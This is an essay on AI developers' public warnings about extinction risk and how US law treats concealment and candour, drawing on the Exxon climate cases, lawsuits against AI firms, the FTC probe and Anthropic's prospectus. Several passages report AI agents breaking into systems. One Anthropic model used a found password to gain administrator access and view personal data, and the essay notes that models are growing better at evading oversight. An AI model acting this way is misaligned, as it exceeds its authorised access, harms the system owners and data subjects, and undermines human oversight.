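Anthropic passes that test for SB 53. OpenAI has a weaker case. It signed the European code, but it has more often resisted state bills that might have become law while asking for federal laws that did not exist. Meta never warned of extinction, so it can oppose these rules without contradicting itself.

The contrast between the industries is limited because oil companies, besides denying the problem, argued that cutting emissions would cost too much and that it was unfair to act while China did not have to. Both arguments have reappeared almost unchanged in the debate about AI. The AI industry is more divided, however. BP disagreed with the Global Climate Coalition and left it, whereas Anthropic's chief executive has helped pay for a rival campaign.

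### What the midterms may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to continue to differ, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight of AI companies. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, which will have impressed politicians in both parties.

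Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, before the election, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers that month were more willing to regulate AI than before, though perhaps not quickly. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump can veto any that pass. A law that only made the Accord's promises compulsory might have the best chance, since six of the largest companies have already said they will keep them.

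Democrats can also act without Trump's signature. Committee chairs can order executives to testify under oath and demand internal documents. Lawmakers could then find out whether the companies' private risk assessments match their public warnings, and what their lobbyists were saying at the same time.

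## How does the law treat concealment and candour?

Congress can demand a company's internal documents, and each side in an American lawsuit can make the other hand over relevant ones. A court can order a company to pay for harm or to stop causing it. A company's past statements about a danger matter in nearly all these cases, but the same warning can help it against one claim and hurt it against another.

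### The legal ideas

A deception claim accuses a company of misleading its customers or investors. Under many American consumer protection laws, a state must show that the company said or omitted something that would probably mislead a reasonable person about a matter they care about, but it does not have to prove that the company meant to lie. A company can often lawfully say nothing about a subject, though it may break the law if it tells only part of the truth.

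Manufacturers also have a legal duty to warn users about dangers they know of or should know of. The "should know" standard prevents a company from escaping the duty by not investigating. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, who had installed asbestos insulation for 33 years. The court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and must test its products.

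A careless company is generally liable only for foreseeable harm, meaning the kind of harm that a reasonable company would have expected. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote a formula for deciding how much care a company owes. It is careless if it fails to take a precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident without it, and $L$ the loss the accident would cause. Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a hospital's computers and doing $20 million of damage. The expected loss is $1 million, so a developer that refused to spend $300,000 to prevent the break-in would be careless. If the chance were only 0.1%, the expected loss would be $20,000 and the developer could reasonably refuse. A developer that has published the higher probability will find it hard to argue for the lower one in court.

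A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or a river. Governments have extended the idea to dangerous products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it harmed children. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million public nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

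Most of these claims arise under state law, which federal law can override. If a court rules that federal law overrides a claim, the company may never have to answer the evidence against it.

### The case ExxonMobil won

New York's attorney general began investigating ExxonMobil in 2015, soon after the first "Exxon Knew" articles. By the time the case reached trial in October 2019, it was mainly about how the company had planned for future climate policies.

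ExxonMobil had told investors that it allowed for such policies by assuming a "proxy cost" for carbon dioxide, which rose to as much as $80 a tonne by 2040. The state said the company's planners had used lower figures, or none, for many projects. If a project would emit a million tonnes in 2040, planning for $40 a tonne instead of $80 would lower that year's expected costs by $40 million. Investors might then think ExxonMobil was better prepared than it was.

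Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil that December. He found that the company had used two sets of figures because they measured different things. The proxy cost estimated how climate policies around the world would affect demand for oil and gas, while the other figures estimated what governments might charge particular projects for their emissions. He also found the state had not shown that any of this would have misled a reasonable investor. The state produced no testimony from any investor who claimed to have been misled.

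The attorney general lost under the Martin Act, a New York law that does not require proof of intent to deceive. She had dropped her other fraud claims at the end of the trial. Ostrager wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and said he was not absolving ExxonMobil of responsibility for its emissions. The ruling therefore provides very little evidence about whether Mobil's advertorials deceived the public in 1997.

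A second New York case failed for a different reason. New York City had accused ExxonMobil, other oil companies and the API of misleading consumers about how green their products were. In January 2025 a judge dismissed the suit, partly because the city had argued both that its residents knew and cared about climate change and that the companies had fooled them by not mentioning that fossil fuels cause it. It is hard to deceive people by leaving out something they already know. AI developers could make the same argument if accused of hiding the risk of extinction.

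### The Massachusetts case

Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil two days after the New York trial began, making broader accusations under the state's consumer protection law. The state alleged that the company had misled investors about the threat climate change posed to its business, and had misled drivers by promoting its fuels as good for the environment without telling them what burning fuel does to the climate.

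ExxonMobil sought early dismissal of the case under a law that protects people from lawsuits meant to punish them for petitioning the government. The state's highest court ruled in 2022 that the law did not apply to a suit brought by the attorney general.

The documents that came to light in 2026, including the 1992 paper on drilling in a warmer Beaufort Sea, help Massachusetts prove that Exxon took the forecasts seriously, but they do not prove deception by themselves. The state generally has four years to bring a consumer protection claim, so it must connect what Exxon knew with something the company told investors or customers much more recently. Evidence about algae fuel suits such a claim better, because Exxon's scientists doubted the fuel's prospects while the company was advertising it.

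### Suncor v. Boulder

The most important climate case may be decided by which law applies, with the evidence about what Exxon knew hardly mattering. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018. They say the industry should pay part of the heavy expense to local governments of floods and wildfires made worse by climate change, according to Associated Press' *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments’ climate change lawsuits* (2026). Three years after they sued, the Marshall Fire destroyed nearly 1,100 homes in the area, killed two people and did about $2 billion of damage.

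Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead in 2025. The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard the case on 5 October 2026.

The companies argue that state law cannot govern claims about gases that cross every border. Carbon dioxide from a car in Texas or a power station in India warms Colorado as much as carbon dioxide from Boulder does. The companies say that if each state could make them pay for that warming, a Colorado jury would in effect be setting energy policy for Texas. They say this is a matter for the federal government, and the Trump administration agrees.

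Boulder replies that it wants money for local damage and is not asking a court to limit emissions. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had replaced the judge-made federal law under which states were suing power companies over greenhouse gases. Boulder says that ruling left no federal rule to override its claims, and that states have always been able to compensate their residents for harm.

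The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Big Oil Attempts to Divert Attention from Climate Deception* treats the companies' alleged deception as central to the case. If that is right, Boulder's position is stronger, because states have long punished misleading sales practices. But Boulder wants compensation for damage done by greenhouse gases, most of which came from elsewhere. To link that damage to deception, it would have to show how much less fuel people would have burned if the companies had been honest, which is hard for courts and historians alike to estimate.

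The justices seemed wary of letting so many lawsuits proceed but torn over the law. Ford called the outcome an open question (*The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, 2026). Only eight of the nine justices heard the argument because Samuel Alito had withdrawn from the case (CBS News, *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*, 2026). A 4–4 tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place without settling the question for other states.

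No jury has heard Boulder's evidence in the eight years since it sued. The Supreme Court has yet to rule and normally finishes the term's cases by early July. Its decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). Republicans in Congress introduced bills in September that would protect the companies whatever the court decides.

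### Using the warnings as evidence

Lawyers who sue oil companies spend years looking for documents that contradict what the companies said in public. When four non-profits sued five AI developers on 12 November 2026, they relied largely on quotes from public statements by the developers' leaders.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a state court in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

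The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, and this suit accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance. According to Swenson, they say the developers are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The law does not let private plaintiffs collect damages, so they are asking for a court order rather than money.

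Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the attacks by AI agents that summer and then turns to the executives' warnings. It repeats the companies' predictions of catastrophe and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," whereas plaintiffs usually accuse a company of lying about its product.

The California lead paint case shows why AI executives' public warnings could matter in court. The court held the paint companies liable because they knew about the danger when they promoted the paint, and lawyers had to search decades of records to prove it. An AI developer whose chief executive has put the chance of disaster at 25% would struggle to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

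The quotations are not equally useful against every defendant:

- OpenAI could point out that it did not exist when Altman made his best-known remarks in 2015.
- Amodei's 25% did not refer specifically to extinction.
- Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, years before he founded xAI.
- Google DeepMind published a paper saying that AI as capable as people could arrive by 2030 and could do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity".
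- Mark Zuckerberg had written only that superhuman AI raised safety concerns, including whether people could keep control of it.

The case against Meta therefore depends much more on what independent experts say and on what AI models have already done.

### Why the suit may fail

The plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property before they can argue about extinction. They say they had to move resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the group had not spent the resources on the lawsuit itself, so the plaintiffs may be able to meet this requirement.

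It will be harder to show that a disaster is likely enough for a court to act now. Judges can stop a nuisance before it happens, but they usually want evidence that the harm is likely to happen fairly soon. A 10% or 25% chance of human extinction is terrifying, but an executive who gives that estimate is also saying that extinction probably won't happen. The summer's break-ins are much firmer evidence because they took place. However, a judge worried about break-ins could order the companies to test their models more safely without forbidding new ones.

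The size of the request is another problem. California courts can refuse to hear unfair competition cases that would require them to make complicated economic policy, and whether to halt AI development is a very complicated policy question. An order against five companies would also leave their competitors, including those in China, free to continue. Developers usually make this argument against stopping alone, though here five of the largest would stop at once.

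Federal law is a weaker defence for AI developers than for oil companies because Congress has not passed a general AI safety law that could override state claims. That could change if Congress passes the three-year ban on state rules that two of its members drafted in June. A broad win for the oil companies in the Boulder case might also encourage AI developers to argue that their technology is a national matter that state courts should not decide.

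*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and that the other companies did not immediately respond.

### Ordinary deception

Warnings about extinction have not protected AI developers from ordinary deception claims. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was for children. Eight states sued the company in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others.

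The plaintiffs in these suits accuse OpenAI of understating the dangers of a product people already use. Altman's warnings about superhuman AI don't rebut that accusation, because a parent who has read that AI may one day escape human control still doesn't know whether it is safe to let a lonely 14-year-old talk to a chatbot all night.

The states' demands also draw on the debate about extinction. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal listed that request as still pending in November. The eight states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing AI that improves itself unless the company can ensure that the AI follows human values. OpenAI told Florida that it had paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, not for one company.

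### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. News of the inquiry came out on 30 September, when *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked it to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

Two weeks later the agency sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. It asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A subpoena is used to gather evidence and does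 not mean the agency has found wrongdoing.

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A request for marketing materials makes sense if the FTC is looking for deception, since investigators can compare an advertisement that promises safety with the company's own test results. Historians compared Exxon's memos with its public statements in the same way, but the FTC can make the comparison while a company's executives are still in their jobs.

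Unfairness does not depend on what a company said. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. A frank warning might help a company if customers could respond by not buying the product, but it would help much less if the victim was a business that an AI agent had broken into.

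### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission on the day the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how the company's lawyers would handle the end of civilisation as a risk to investors.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned investors of existential risk. It also told them that its models might improve faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures, and that the models were getting better at evading oversight.

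Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contains a serious misstatement or leaves out something important. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company therefore has a strong reason to list everything that could go wrong, because shareholders can't easily sue over a danger they read about before buying.

A company can still mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as if it were only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Google's parent company to continue for roughly this reason. The company had warned about security problems in general without mentioning one it had already found. Anthropic avoided this mistake when it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It also described how one of them used a password it had found to gain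 administrator access and view someone's personal information.

Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who takes extinction risk seriously, thought the prospectus was not candid enough. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an everyday engineering problem. On this reading, Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and played the danger down "quite a lot".

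Evan Hubinger has said publicly that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. If internal documents showed that Anthropic's directors were much more frightened than the prospectus suggests, shareholders could accuse the company of giving investors a more comforting account than it used itself, much as New York accused ExxonMobil of doing. They would still have to show that the difference mattered to a reasonable investor, which New York failed to do.

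Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also sets out an unusual duty for the company's directors. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors legal room to give up profit for safety, but the public has very little power to make them do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty.

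### A warning does not make a product safe

A warning is most useful to a company when it is specific and reaches the person in danger. Someone who reads a label warning against using a heater near curtains learns what could happen and how to prevent it, but a ChatGPT user learns neither from "AI could cause human extinction." A company that has talked about extinction for ten years may therefore still have failed to warn its customers about the danger that hurt them.

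A company also usually cannot write a warning instead of fixing the product. Many American courts consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. For example, a warning sticker does not excuse a saw manufacturer that could have added a guard at reasonable cost. An AI developer could similarly be liable for testing a model with a live internet connection if it could have tested the model just as well without one.

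This argument is limited because a plaintiff can't point to a safer design if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. The alternative would be not to build it, and courts have rarely held that a whole type of product should not exist.

People who never chose the product have the strongest case. In 1969 California's Supreme Court allowed crash victims to sue the manufacturer of a new car that had hit theirs after part of its drive shaft came loose. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect a car and choose whether to buy it. Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's agents attacked it. If AI ever threatened everyone, almost all the victims would be bystanders, and no terms of service would affect their claims.

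The table sets out how a company's earlier statements affect each kind of claim.

| Claim | If the company hid the danger | If the company announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Stronger, especially if it also reassured people | Weaker for that danger, but not for others |
| Failure to warn | Stronger | Weaker if the warning was specific and reached the victim |
| Carelessness | Plaintiffs must prove what it knew or should have known | Its own words help to prove that the harm was foreseeable |
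| Dangerous design | A safer design still matters most | The same, and the company cannot easily call the risk a surprise |
| Public nuisance | Internal documents may prove knowledge | Public statements may prove knowledge |

It is not yet certain that AI counts as a product under American law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims over a chatbot made by Character.AI, after her teenage son killed himself. The European Union's new product liability rules explicitly cover software, and apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under those rules, a maker can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that has spent years warning about loss of control would find that defence harder to make.

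### Does this reward silence?

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Seventeen days after Anthropic filed the prospectus, non-profits used such statements against it in a legal complaint. They also quoted an amended version of the prospectus, which Anthropic had filed two days before the complaint.

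A cautious lawyer might therefore advise AI executives to stop talking about extinction, because silence would give plaintiffs less to quote. Plaintiffs might eventually find the same fears in internal emails, but they would first have to persuade a judge to let the case go far enough for them to demand those emails. Exxon's experience suggests that this can take decades, and the company has still not lost a trial over what it told the public about the climate.

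Silence also carries legal risks. A company selling shares must tell investors about serious risks. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Since the asbestos cases, a manufacturer has not been able to defend itself simply by saying it didn't know what an expert would have known.

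Companies may be more tempted to avoid testing than to conceal the results, because an unwelcome result creates a document that a plaintiff can use. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, made this argument about chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Victims had to prove that a chemical had caused their illness, which they could rarely do without research that only the manufacturer could carry out. Wagner proposed that if a company had not done basic safety tests, courts should presume that its product had caused the harm and let the company try to prove otherwise. A similar rule for AI would make an honest system card a form of legal protection for the developer.

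Lawmakers could also protect some kinds of candour directly. American courts do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof that the owner was careless, because owners might otherwise leave the danger in place. People who sue over a plane crash also cannot use the federal accident board's report as evidence. Protecting AI incident reports in the same way would give developers less reason to hide a break-in, and victims could still use the original records to prove what happened. Protecting a chief executive's remarks in a television interview would be harder to justify.

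Another answer is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under this rule, it matters much less what the company knew or said, so the company has less to gain from silence. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems.

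Weil was mainly worried about disasters so large that nobody could sue afterwards or the company could not pay. A developer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay for. So Weil wants courts to charge extra for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Let $H$ be the harm from a small accident and $p$ its probability, and let $L$ be the loss from a related catastrophe and $q$ its probability. To make the company pay for both risks through the small accident alone, a court would charge it

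$$\text{damages} = H + \frac{q}{p} L$$

Suppose the small accident has a 10% chance of happening and would do $10 million of harm, and the catastrophe has a 0.01% chance and would do $100 billion. The second term is then (0.01% ÷ 10%) × $100 billion, or $100 million, so the developer would pay $110 million in total. This would give it a reason to treat a minor break-in as a warning about a major one.

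But $q$ would be a guess, and lawyers for the two sides would make very different guesses. A developer's public estimates would be the obvious place to start, so this part of Weil's plan could bring back the reward for silence that strict liability removes. American judges also usually reserve extra damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has said that these damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm, and in this example they are exactly ten times as large.

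Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, would require more candour from AI developers. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's prospectus covers AI's risks to its shareholders but not to the public, and proposes a second document called a "Public Risk Statement". It would explain, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti has also compiled a register of 103 AI risks, including a fraud-detection system that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands. A public statement could warn bystanders of dangers they would otherwise learn about only after an accident, but without some legal protection it would also give their lawyers more material to use in lawsuits.

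Weil also wants developers to carry insurance before they train or release dangerous systems, so that victims of a large accident could collect their damages. Insurers would have to price the risk, and if they could inspect a developer's models, the developer could not get cheaper cover merely by keeping quiet about the dangers. But Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the worst AI accidents. If that is true, a strict insurance requirement would stop some models from being built.
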